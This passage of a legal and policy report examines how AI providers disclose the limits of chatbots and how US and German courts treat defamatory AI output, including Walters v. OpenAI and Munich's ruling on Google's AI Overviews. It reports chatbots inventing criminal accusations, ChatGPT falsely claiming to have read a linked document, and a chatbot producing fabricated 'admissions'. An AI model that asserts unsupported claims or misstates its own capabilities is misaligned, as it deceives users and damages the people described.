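*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, reports another experiment, with 308 participants. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources or when the explanations contained contradictions.

The two results are compatible because Ding and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues measured whether people used it. Sources can improve decisions if people read them, and a provider can make that more likely by quoting the relevant passage next to the claim instead of listing links at the end. If the claim is about a person with a common name, the quoted passage should include identifying details, such as a workplace or middle name. Otherwise the user may confirm that the source reports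 a conviction without noticing that it concerns someone else.

### The disappearance of medical warnings

Providers have sometimes reduced their disclosure of limitations. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) examined models released between 2022 and 2025, using 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions. The study searched the models' outputs for phrases warning that the system could not replace professional medical advice.

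The share of outputs with a warning fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for images. By 2025, most of the models gave no such warnings.

Providers can reasonably drop warnings that users ignore, as long as they keep those on doubtful answers. With warnings on only about 1% of answers, they probably did not keep them all, unless almost every answer was reliable. The study shows that a warning built into a model's answers can disappear with the next model, while the notice below the text box stays the same. It concerned medical advice, so it does not show whether warnings about real people have also declined.

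### Six ways to disclose a limitation

| Form | What the reader can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | Some of the system's answers are wrong | It is the same for true and false answers |
| Warning beside the answer | This answer or claim is doubtful | The system must detect the doubt, and answers without a warning may look safe |
| Stated confidence | How likely the claim is to be right | It misleads if the stated confidence does not match the real error rate |
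| Source links | Where to check the claim | The source may not support it, or may concern someone else |
| Abstention | The system lacks reliable knowledge | The user loses some correct answers |
| Published error rates | How often the system was wrong on a test | The test may not cover people like the one described |

Published error rates are most useful to deployers and regulators, who can compare products and demand details of the tests. An average error rate can falsely reassure users.

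Confidence figures are easy to check with enough data. If only 700 of 1,000 claims marked "90% sure" are true, the figure does more harm than a vague warning, because it looks like a measurement. Before showing these figures to users, a provider should therefore test them separately on claims about little-known people.

Abstention differs from the other five because the system never makes the doubtful claim. It protects the person described even if the user is careless, so it is the best choice for accusations the system cannot support.

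### A biography of a little-known doctor

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a biography of Dr X, a family doctor in Leeds. The system searches the web and finds her practice's staff page, which gives her name and job. It also finds a conference programme and a news report about a disciplinary hearing, both naming a Dr X without saying where she works. A careless system would combine all three, add a plausible medical school and write a fluent paragraph. Underneath, the user would see a standing disclaimer:

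> This assistant can make mistakes. Check important information.

The user cannot tell that the staff page supports only the job, that no source supports the medical school claim, or that the hearing may concern another doctor. To follow the advice, the user would have to check every claim, including the correct ones, and most people would check none or only the one that surprised them.

A specific notice could read:

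> I found more than one doctor with this name. The practice's website confirms that Dr X works there as a family doctor. I left out where she trained because I found no reliable source for it, and I left out results that I could not match to her. You can check her registration on the official medical register, using her registration number if you have it.

With this notice, the user can accept the job title after one click, supply another detail to identify the right doctor, and check the register for the most important fact. The user also knows that the medical school is missing because the search did not find it, not because the doctor lacks training.

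The notice does not mention the disciplinary hearing. Saying "I could not confirm whether she faced a disciplinary hearing" would be honest, but it would introduce the user to the accusation. The system should establish whose record it is before mentioning a serious allegation. The official register is a better place to look because it identifies each doctor individually.

To write such a notice, the system has to distinguish between people with the same name and check each claim against its source. This takes more computing and will sometimes fail, but it also improves the answer because the system can drop any unsupported claims it finds.

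A deployer would need different information about the same weakness. With invented figures, the provider's notice to a company that runs a directory of doctors might read:

> In our tests with web search, 2% of claims about well-known people were wrong, compared with 9% for people mentioned on fewer than five web pages. Errors were most common when several people shared a name. We recommend supplying a registration number with each request.

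The company could then add registration numbers to its requests, or choose not to generate biographies. A regulator could ask for the test questions and the marking that produced the 9%, and check whether the provider had warned the company before selling it the model.

### The person who never sees the notice

The most serious objection to relying on disclosure is that it depends on users to check claims, while the person described suffers the harm if they don't. A doctor who is falsely accused cannot make patients read the notice. Even if most users are careful, at least one is likely to believe a false accusation that many people see. If 20 users see it and each independently has a 90% chance of checking and rejecting it, the chance that at least one believes it is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

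Providers can fairly reply that the user often has information the system lacks. The patient may know where Dr X works, or have met her, and so can tell that a profile describes someone else. But this is a better reason to ask the user a question before answering than to add a warning afterwards. Asking "Do you mean the family doctor in Leeds?" draws on the same knowledge and can prevent the false statement.

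Disclosing limitations to deployers and regulators also protects Dr X more directly than disclosing them to users, because her protection then doesn't depend on each reader being careful. A directory operator that learns of the 9% error rate can change its product for everyone, and a regulator can demand that it do so.

A detailed notice can also be used against the provider that wrote it. Once a provider has documented that its system confuses doctors with the same name, it will struggle to argue that a warning was the only reasonable step. The European taskforce on ChatGPT has said that openness about a system's limits does not satisfy the accuracy principle, and whether a warning defeats a defamation claim is a separate question for the courts. Choosing not to measure the problem, as a cautious lawyer might advise, can also hurt the provider. In Canada, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner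 and its provincial counterparts counted OpenAI's failure to measure accuracy against the company.

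## When is an AI company liable for defamation in the United States?

No American court appears to have awarded damages against an AI company for a chatbot's false statement about a person. In Georgia, OpenAI won the best-known case in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. In 2026 judges in Delaware and Illinois allowed claims against Google to continue, but neither decided who should win. All of these cases are difficult because liability under American defamation law depends on what a publisher knew or should have done, and no employee of an AI company chooses a chatbot's words or reads them before the user does.

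### What a claimant has to prove

Defamation is mostly state law, so the details vary. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, the radio host Mark Walters (2025) lists the elements in Georgia. The defendant must have made a false and defamatory statement about the claimant, communicated it to someone else without a legal privilege to do so, and been at least negligent. The claimant must also show harm, unless the statement is of a kind the law treats as harmful in itself, such as an accusation of crime. Lawyers call communicating the statement "publication", but one reader is enough, so a chatbot's answer to a single user can qualify.

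The required degree of fault depends on who the claimant is. A private person generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher with ordinary professional skill. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", a standard that the US Supreme Court derived from the constitutional protection of free speech in 1964. It means that the defendant knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for the truth by publishing it while aware that it was probably false, whether or not they acted out of spite.

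The claimant must prove actual malice with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil claims. If the defendant is an organisation, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice.

Some people are famous enough to be public figures on every subject. Many more are limited-purpose public figures, who have joined a particular public controversy and must prove actual malice only for statements related to it. When a statement concerns a matter of public interest, private people too must prove actual malice to recover punitive damages or damages that the court presumes without proof of harm.

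### The questions behind Walters v. OpenAI

Fred Riehl edits AmmoLand.com, a news site about gun rights. In 2023 he also sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On 3 May that year the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington State, and Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs what happened from the chat logs and Riehl's testimony.

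Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, which ChatGPT summarised correctly. He then started a new conversation and supplied only a link. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When he entered the link again, it apologised, said it had reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit accusing an unnamed treasurer of embezzlement. He asked again whether it could read the link, and it answered yes and named the treasurer as Mark Walters.

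Walters was a friend of Riehl's and had never been the foundation's treasurer. Nobody had accused him of embezzlement. ChatGPT still went on to produce the text of an entire complaint against him, with a case number from an unrelated case.

Riehl searched the web for the accusation, found nothing, and then called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was invented. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters entered exactly the same prompts, but ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation.

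### The three grounds on which OpenAI won

Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. In January 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case, in a short order that gave no reasons. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed evidence allows only one result.

The judge first held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as fact. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), she relied on ChatGPT's statements that it could not open links and that its knowledge ended at a certain date, and on OpenAI's general disclaimers. One disclaimer, under the text box, warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". She also relied on the fact that Riehl himself had not believed the answer.

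Riehl's disbelief was not complete. OpenAI's brief acknowledges in a footnote that Riehl testified he suspected at one point that ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in non-public files. Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge's finding that a user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it", but a reader who tries to verify an accusation has still taken it seriously.

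The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters called no expert to dispute this. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to make things up was itself negligent. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence.

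The judge also classed Walters as at least a limited-purpose public figure because of his prominence in the gun-rights debate, so he had to prove actual malice, which he also could not do. Walters had objected that there was no public controversy about embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT invented one. He pointed out that the Enron scandal was a controversy about corporate fraud, not energy, even though Enron traded energy. His objection deserves more attention than it received, because if a person's field of work defines the controversy, a campaigner or academic who speaks publicly about that field may have to prove actual malice when a chatbot falsely accuses them of a crime connected to it.

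Walters's claim also failed because he could not recover damages. A court can normally presume harm from an accusation of crime, but Walters rebutted that presumption by testifying that the answer had not harmed him. He also could not seek punitive damages because he had never requested a correction, as Georgia law requires.

Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that each ground was enough by itself. The ruling therefore does not show whether disclaimers would have protected OpenAI from liability if Riehl had believed the story and Walters had lost work over it. Goldman, who thinks Walters should never have sued, considers the case too weak to teach much about stronger ones. Lambert (2025) lists facts in *Defamation in the AI Age* that could change the result: many people receive the statement, someone believes it, the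 claimant has already notified the company, or the claimant can prove financial loss. Later claimants allege all of these.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist in Tennessee, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, on 24 July 2026. At this stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the claimant could win by proving them. The following account is therefore Starbuck's, although Google did not argue that its systems' statements about him were true.

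In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. He complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted another complaint in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini.

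Starbuck also sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 later outputs, dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025. They included invented accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record he does not have, and a claim that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Claims Journal reported that the ruling could make Google liable for what Bard produced, but the 22 outputs do not include Bard's statements from 2023. Starbuck uses the Bard statements as evidence that Google knew of the problem.

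Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that Google accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to make them hallucinate. Google also argued that no recipient of the 22 statements had been identified. This could be a complete defence if only Starbuck saw them, because a statement made only to its subject is not published. Starbuck alleges that his children and colleagues received them. He also describes two strangers who approached him in 2025. One asked whether assault allegations were true, and the other was apparently convinced that he had joined the riot. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that they would eventually have to find and question these two people.

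Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished it. Cason ruled after the parties had exchanged evidence, so she knew which warnings Riehl had seen and how he understood the answer, while Adams had no such record. Delaware law also does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement, so disbelief like Riehl's would not by itself defeat a claim there. And Walters had never told OpenAI about the error, whereas Starbuck says he warned Google before the 22 outputs appeared.

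Adams declined to weigh Google's disclaimers for a similar reason. Starbuck's complaint did not mention them and Google did not attach them to its motion, so she could not tell how they were worded, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them. She left their effect to a later stage and did not hold that they were inadequate.

### The chatbot's "admissions"

Starbuck bases some of his allegations on the chatbot's own output. He says it produced text admitting that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google pointed out that Starbuck contradicts himself by asking the court to believe this output while calling the system a habitual source of falsehoods.

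Adams accepted both allegations for the time being. She reasoned that the system might track what it tells users and be able to examine its own design. In Delaware, a plaintiff's success need only be reasonably conceivable, a standard closer to "possible" than to the "plausible" that federal courts require. Under that standard, she could not assume that the chatbot was wrong or that Starbuck had manipulated it.

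Her reasoning is procedurally defensible, but the admissions are very weak evidence. A language model asked how many people it has misled can make up an exact-looking number, just as it can make up a stranger's birthday. Google's usage logs, which Starbuck can now request, are a much better source. Adams also noted that invented sources can support a finding of actual malice. That inference works for journalists, who know when they have made up a source, but a model can invent a newspaper article without anyone at the company intending or noticing it.

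The decision settles very little about AI. Google assumed for this motion that a chatbot's output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether Starbuck's claim is ultimately viable. *Walters* also survived a motion to dismiss, but OpenAI won the case 16 months later.

### The other cases

None of the following cases has led to an award of damages.

| Case | What the claimant relies on | Latest known status |
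|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | An invented accusation of embezzlement, read by one person | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | A chatbot's claim that he joined the Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
| Battle v. Microsoft | A summary that merged him with a convicted namesake | In arbitration as of October 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Customers who left after reading a false AI Overview | Dispute over which court should hear it still pending in October 2025 |
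| Starbuck v. Google | 22 outputs that followed repeated complaints | Allowed to proceed in July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | False statements that continued after complaints and an apology | Partly allowed to proceed in September 2026, amended in October |

Settlements and arbitration have kept courts from deciding some of the questions. Starbuck settled with Meta four months after suing, so no court ruled on his claim. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million, but the company persuaded the court to send the dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides it instead of a judge.

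Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, gives the clearest account of financial harm. It sued in March 2025 after an AI Overview stated that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. It says customers ended their contracts after reading this. If it can prove that, Google will find it harder to argue that no reasonable reader takes such a statement as fact. Google moved the case to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked the court to send it back to state court. As a company, Wolf River has no rights under data protection law, so defamation law matters more to it than to an individual like Holmen.

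James Keene's case is further along. According to his complaint, AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Chicago, let part of the claim proceed. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, which Bot Mutiny describes in detail. It adds several statements from 2026 and names people who he says saw the same or similar results. The complaint gives his claim as at least $2.5 million on one page and "$250.000.000" on another, without explaining the difference. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

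Durkin's ruling may be more significant than Adams's in one respect, because federal courts require a claim to be plausible, not just conceivable. Durkin treated Keene as a limited-purpose public figure, so Keene still has to prove actual malice.

### Can a disclaimer defeat a reasonable reader's belief?

The companies rely on the settled principle that a court must read a statement in context, including any warnings around it. OpenAI cited a case in which a television host said that a news network "really literally is paid Russian propaganda". The court held that no reasonable viewer would have taken this as a factual claim. OpenAI argues that if exaggeration can turn an apparent fact into opinion, repeated warnings of error can do the same for a chatbot's answer. Google makes a similar argument in its dispute with Keene. It told the court in January 2026 that the disclaimers on AI Overviews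 would stop ordinary users from believing that the overviews convey facts, according to Mealey's, in *Google* (2026).

Clay Calvert, writing for the think tank AEI, sees a practical benefit in the *Walters* result because it rewards companies for being open about their products' faults. If courts ignored warnings, or treated them only as proof of guilt, companies would have a reason to keep quiet about those faults.

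But this argument goes too far. As Calvert explains in another AEI commentary, OpenAI's position implies that users should treat ChatGPT's output as fiction for the purposes of defamation law. The company does not sell it as fiction, and people use it to find things out. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is no point in bringing this kind of lawsuit. Walters compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who begins each story with "I don't know if this is true or not, but", and such a gossip can still ruin a reputation.

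*Walters* better supports a narrower rule, based on what the reader knew about the particular answer. Riehl had the real complaint in front of him, sat on the board of the organisation supposedly robbed, and had just read that ChatGPT could not open the link, so he could tell that this answer was unreliable. The standing notice under the text box warned only that some answers are unreliable, and experiments suggest that such general warnings do little to help readers pick out the wrong ones. A Wolf River customer who reads an AI Overview has none of Riehl's knowledge, and the First Nation leaders who cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert had none either.

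A court must also know whether the reader saw a warning. Google told Durkin that a notice said AI "may include mistakes", but he found a factual dispute over whether the notice had appeared. This question will probably recur, because many more users see a search summary in passing than sign up for a chatbot and accept its terms.

### Does a complaint create fault if the falsehood returns?

Walters argued that OpenAI's disclaimers proved actual malice, since a company that warns of false statements knows it is making them. He quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". This argument is weak because actual malice concerns a particular statement. If 5% of a system's statements about people are false, its provider knows that some will be false, but also that any one of them is probably true.

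Once a company has checked a specific complaint and found the statement false, it knows that any repetition will be false too. Volokh has argued since 2023 that a company that is told of a particular falsehood and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop it may then have the knowledge or recklessness that the law requires. This approach avoids the strict liability that Cason rejected, because the company is not liable for an error it had no reason to suspect.

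It also answers the main technical defence. OpenAI's expert testified in *Walters* that no developer can monitor the factual accuracy of every answer as the model writes it. Stopping one known falsehood is a much smaller task, and OpenAI's blocks on certain names, though crude, make it hard to argue that nothing could be done.

Keene's allegations show the strength of the approach and its limits. He says that he complained on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately for "an unknown error". He alleges that a year after the apology, on 15 June 2026, Google's AI Overview repeated almost the same falsehood, stating that he was serving life without parole.

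Notice is harder to establish for his newer examples. In September 2026 an AI Overview called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and another described a ten-year sentence for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. Keene denies that he was a kingpin or committed any weapons offence. But Google would not obviously learn from a complaint about an invented life sentence for murder that a different summary exaggerates his drug dealing. The more errors a single complaint is taken to cover, the closer Google comes to having to guarantee the accuracy of everything its system writes about the person who complained.

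Starbuck's letters raise the same problem, because Adams had not seen them. She accepted that they might have identified the same 22 statements, reached the people who control the outputs, and been ignored. Google can still show that the letters concerned other statements, or that the responsible engineers never learned of the letters. The legal department's knowledge may not be enough, since the people responsible for the publication must themselves have had actual malice. A sensible court would be reluctant to let a company avoid liability by failing to pass complaints on to those people, but no ruling has settled how the requirement applies to a system that a large team builds and runs.

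Companies can also object that a complaint does not prove a statement false. A person who was convicted of a crime may deny it, and a provider that blocked every disputed statement would suppress true ones. This is a good reason to let the company investigate before it acts, particularly when reliable sources support the statement, but it hardly justifies inaction when the supposed source does not exist, which the company can usually confirm in minutes.

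Notice matters less for private people, who need only show negligence. They could call an expert, which Walters did not do, to explain what a careful provider does. The expert could point to having the model decline to answer when unsure, checking for people with the same name, and testing accuracy on biographies, which OpenAI had not done for the model Riehl used. However, Goldman warns that courts may measure negligence against industry practice, which the largest companies mostly set themselves.

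### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network, even if the network knew about the post. If the immunity covered chatbots, disclaimers and notice would hardly matter, because courts would dismiss most claims at the start.

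Section 230 does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information at issue. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) argues that it therefore does not protect AI-generated content. In *Walters*, for example, Riehl supplied a link and a request for a summary, and no website contained the accusation, so only the company whose system wrote the accusation could have created it.

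The argument for immunity is stronger when a system repeats what others have published. An overview that copies a libellous sentence from a web page, with a link, resembles an ordinary search result. After a Munich court ordered Google to stop making false claims in AI Overviews, a company spokesperson used language that would suit this argument, describing the overviews as "designed to reflect the information that exists on the web" (quoted in Security Management). The argument may also be stronger when a user dictates an accusation and asks the chatbot only to correct the grammar.

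Summaries fall somewhere between copying and invention. When a summary reports a charge but omits the acquittal, every word may come from the source, but the system creates the false impression. In Battle's case, only Bing connected the two men, so it would be odd to treat the people who wrote the web pages about them as the source of that connection.

In the two best-documented cases, OpenAI did not seek summary judgment against Walters on Section 230 grounds, and Google did not include Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's claim. The companies may doubt that it applies, or they may not want to risk a ruling that it does not. Keene's case would be a poor test of the defense because the AI Overview attributed his life sentence to Wikipedia, but according to his complaint the Wikipedia article contained no such claim.

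## How have German and other courts ruled?

German courts have ordered xAI and Google to stop spreading specific falsehoods generated by their AI systems. An association won the first of these orders in Hamburg in September 2025, and two publishing companies won another in Munich in May 2026. In autumn 2026, a court in Aachen granted a similar order to a doctor whom Google's AI Mode had confused with another professor. All three are interim orders from regional courts, and Google announced it would appeal the Munich ruling.

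### Injunctions without proof of fault

In Germany, a false statement that damages someone's reputation can violate their general right of personality, which courts derive from the constitution's protection of human dignity and personal freedom. Companies and associations have a narrower version of the right that protects their social standing, for example as a business. The usual remedy is an injunction, a court order not to repeat the statement. The claimant must show a risk of repetition, but need not show that the defendant was careless or knew the statement was false. A separate claim for damages does require fault.

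Mark Walters lost to OpenAI in Georgia partly because he could not show negligence. He would not have needed to show it to get an injunction in Germany. Martin Bernklau's criminal complaint about Copilot failed because no real person counted as the author, but a civil court can order whoever is responsible for a violation to stop it.

Munich Regional Court I (2026) explained how judges assess a statement. People must generally tolerate true factual claims, even harmful ones, but not false ones. An opinion cannot be true or false, so the judge weighs the speaker's freedom of expression against the harm, and gives less protection to an opinion that rests on a false factual claim. Claimants normally have to show that a factual claim is false, but if it could seriously damage a reputation, the speaker has to show that it is true.

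German case law makes an exception for search engines. It distinguishes direct infringers, who cause a violation by their own conduct, from indirect infringers, who contribute to someone else's. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine that shows links to other people's pages is only an indirect infringer and has to act only once someone notifies it of a specific violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that people could not use the internet without search engines, and that a search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages and so cannot investigate what they wrote.

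The same court had ruled on Google's autocomplete in 2013. It treated the suggested search terms as Google's own content, but required Google to act only after learning of a violation. In the recent cases, courts have had to decide whether either rule fits whole answers that a company's AI has written.

### Campact v. xAI

On 6 August 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied to a German user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included several environmental groups and Campact, a campaigning association described as getting a high share of its money from the federal budget. Grok cited television news and parliamentary reports. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, Campact did not have tax-privileged status at the time either.

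The Hamburg Regional Court (LG Hamburg, 2025) banned the statement on 23 September. It decided without a hearing because the post was still online. The claim was damaging enough in context that xAI bore the burden of proving it true. xAI had an opportunity to respond but offered nothing to support the claim, so the court treated it as false.

It made no difference to the court that a machine had written the post. The court reasoned that users of X do not discount a claim merely because it comes from an AI account, and that they would give Grok's statements extra weight because Grok described them as fact-based. It also found that xAI had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on an account it ran.

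The order contains only nine short paragraphs, and xAI did not contest the facts, so other courts may not give it much weight. It also concerned a public post. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* describes a Hamburg ruling, reported in March 2026, that holds chatbot operators liable for false statements if these are publicly accessible. That case also involved Grok and an association's funding. But the entry, which AI software wrote, gives no date or case number, so the ruling could be either a new decision or the September order. If liability depends on public access, operators might not be liable for a falsehood in a private chat, such as the murder story that ChatGPT gave Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

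### How Google's overview merged the publishers with other firms

The claimants in Munich were two publishers. One has 12 imprints and runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and the other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", the German for "scam". On 20 January 2026 that search produced an AI Overview that began by affirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It then listed features of the alleged scam, including subscription traps and frequent name changes, and gave readers advice on what to do.

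A second search six days later produced a similar text, which added that the publisher billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after telephone calls that had never taken place. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about a different business and did not mention the publishers. As in Jeffery Battle's case, the system had attributed one party's misconduct to another, but here the two did not share a name.

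The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. That same day, Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They resubmitted the complaint there. On 10 February a search still produced much the same accusations, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious business, so the system could produce a text that distinguished the two.

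### Why the court called the overview Google's own statement

Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information and was at most an indirect infringer. The court disagreed, partly because the overview answered the query with a "yes", arranged the material under headings that appeared in none of the sources, and ended with advice. Its main reason was that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious firms, so that claim could only have come from Google's system. Because Google had introduced the AI and alone had influence over its algorithms, the court held it responsible for the result as a direct infringer.

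The court gave two reasons why the 2018 exception did not apply. First, links already make the information on the internet manageable, so an overview may be convenient but is not essential. Second, Google can compare its own summary with the pages behind it, even though it can't easily check whether someone else's web page is true. The autocomplete ruling did not help Google either, because an autocomplete suggestion is only a search term, whereas the overview gave an answer.

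The judges were also concerned that a victim might have nobody to sue. The linked pages contained no accusations against the publishers. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a false claim that took some checking to disprove could stay online with nobody responsible for it.

The court did not need to decide whether Google's duty to check a statement begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by letter and through the form. It did refuse to limit the duty to obvious violations. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this refusal may eventually matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement it is. That seems right for cases of mistaken identity, because a company that receives a complaint can rarely see at first glance that two people or firms are different, but can often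 find out by reading the sources.

### Could readers have checked the links?

At the hearing, Google argued that users could check the overview against its links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is generally still responsible for it, even if others could disprove it through further research. German press law already applies this principle to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The overview, too, was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

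The Munich court's approach differs from that of the Georgia judge, who relied on OpenAI's warnings and on what one well-informed reader had believed. PPC Land reports that Google relied on a label marking the text as AI-generated, but that argument does not appear in the judgment. The overview contained no warning about its reliability, so the court left open what effect a clear one beside the accusation would have had. Its comparison with headlines suggests that a general notice elsewhere on the page would not have been enough.

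### What the court ordered

The court prohibited eight statements about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000, or lead to up to six months' detention for members of its management. Google also has to pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers had not asked for damages in these proceedings. The court refused to limit the order to Germany, pointing out that EU countries recognise one another's civil judgments.

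Google said the offending texts no longer appeared. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they returned, and nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce them again. A provider therefore can't end such a case just by fixing the answer. This rule suits generative systems well because a false statement can disappear and return, as the accusations against Bernklau did within days.

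The court rejected two requests. The first concerned a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector. This claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and they had not done so. The second concerned a claim that the publishers sold subscriptions unethically. Neither overview contained this claim. Readers might have drawn that conclusion from the overviews, but the court could not prohibit readers' own opinions.

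The court classed some of the accusations as opinions, including the claim that the publishers used dubious practices. It gave these opinions less protection than it would give a human critic's view, because they came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. It saw the feature mainly as part of Google's business. The accusations also rested on the false connection with other firms, which would have weakened a human critic's position too.

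### The appeal

Google told reporters on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, the company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how overviews work in general. No decision on the appeal appears to have been issued by early December 2026.

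Even a ruling on appeal would not settle the law for the whole country. German procedure does not allow interim injunction cases to go to the Federal Court of Justice, so that court can rule on AI Overviews only if someone brings a full action. It may address AI-generated statements sooner in an unfair competition case, in which the higher regional court in Hamm allowed a further appeal in May 2026, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*.

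### A doctor in Aachen

Campact and the publishers are organisations, so their cases left some doubt about whether an individual could win in the same way. The doctor in Aachen had been head of department and professor at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a colleague alerted the doctor on 28 August to the results of a search for his name together with "Freistellung" (release from duties). AI Mode, the part of Google's search that gives longer AI-written answers, attributed to him a release from duties, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned another former university professor.

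He wrote to Google the same day, explained the mistake and asked it to delete the text. Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September did not help either, and searches with other terms produced similar answers. The regional court then issued an interim injunction prohibiting the false statements, as *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reported on 8 October.

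The court held Google responsible as a *Störer*, a term that covers both direct and indirect infringers. Which kind Google was mattered less here than if the doctor had gone straight to court, because he had already written to Google and told it precisely what was wrong. A search company that receives such a letter can compare the cited pages with the complaint and see whether they describe the same professor.

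The Munich reasoning extends to individuals without much difficulty. A person's right of personality includes the protection of human dignity, which a company does not have, so a court should be at least as willing to protect a doctor from an invented conviction as a publisher from an invented scam. Having no one else to sue is just as serious a problem for an individual. When a chatbot answers without any sources, as ChatGPT did when it accused Jonathan Turley, there is no linked page whose publisher might share the blame.

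The Munich judges did not apply the GDPR because it protects only natural persons, but they remarked that it generally takes precedence over national law. Google had raised the GDPR's right to erasure, arguing that the publishers could not use it. A provider sued by an individual could argue that the GDPR displaces the German rules on personality rights, and the Munich judges did not address that argument.

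An individual can also get an injunction far sooner than a regulator's decision. The doctor got his within six weeks of learning about the answer, and Campact got one seven weeks after Grok's post. Holmen's complaint to Norway's regulator was still undecided in October 2026, 19 months after noyb filed it. But a claimant who sues needs a lawyer, risks paying part of the costs, and has to prove what the system wrote. The publishers proved it with copies of the overviews attached to emails and a printout of a results page. Someone who has only heard about a false answer from a stranger may have no such record.

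### Does the Berlin ruling contradict Munich?

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a case about perfume. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode had answered requests for "fragrance twins" by naming cheaper imitations and linking to their sellers. The claimant, part of a group that makes well-known fragrances, argued that Google was using its trademarks to advertise the copies. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected this and held that Google only provides the technical means for presenting other people's content.

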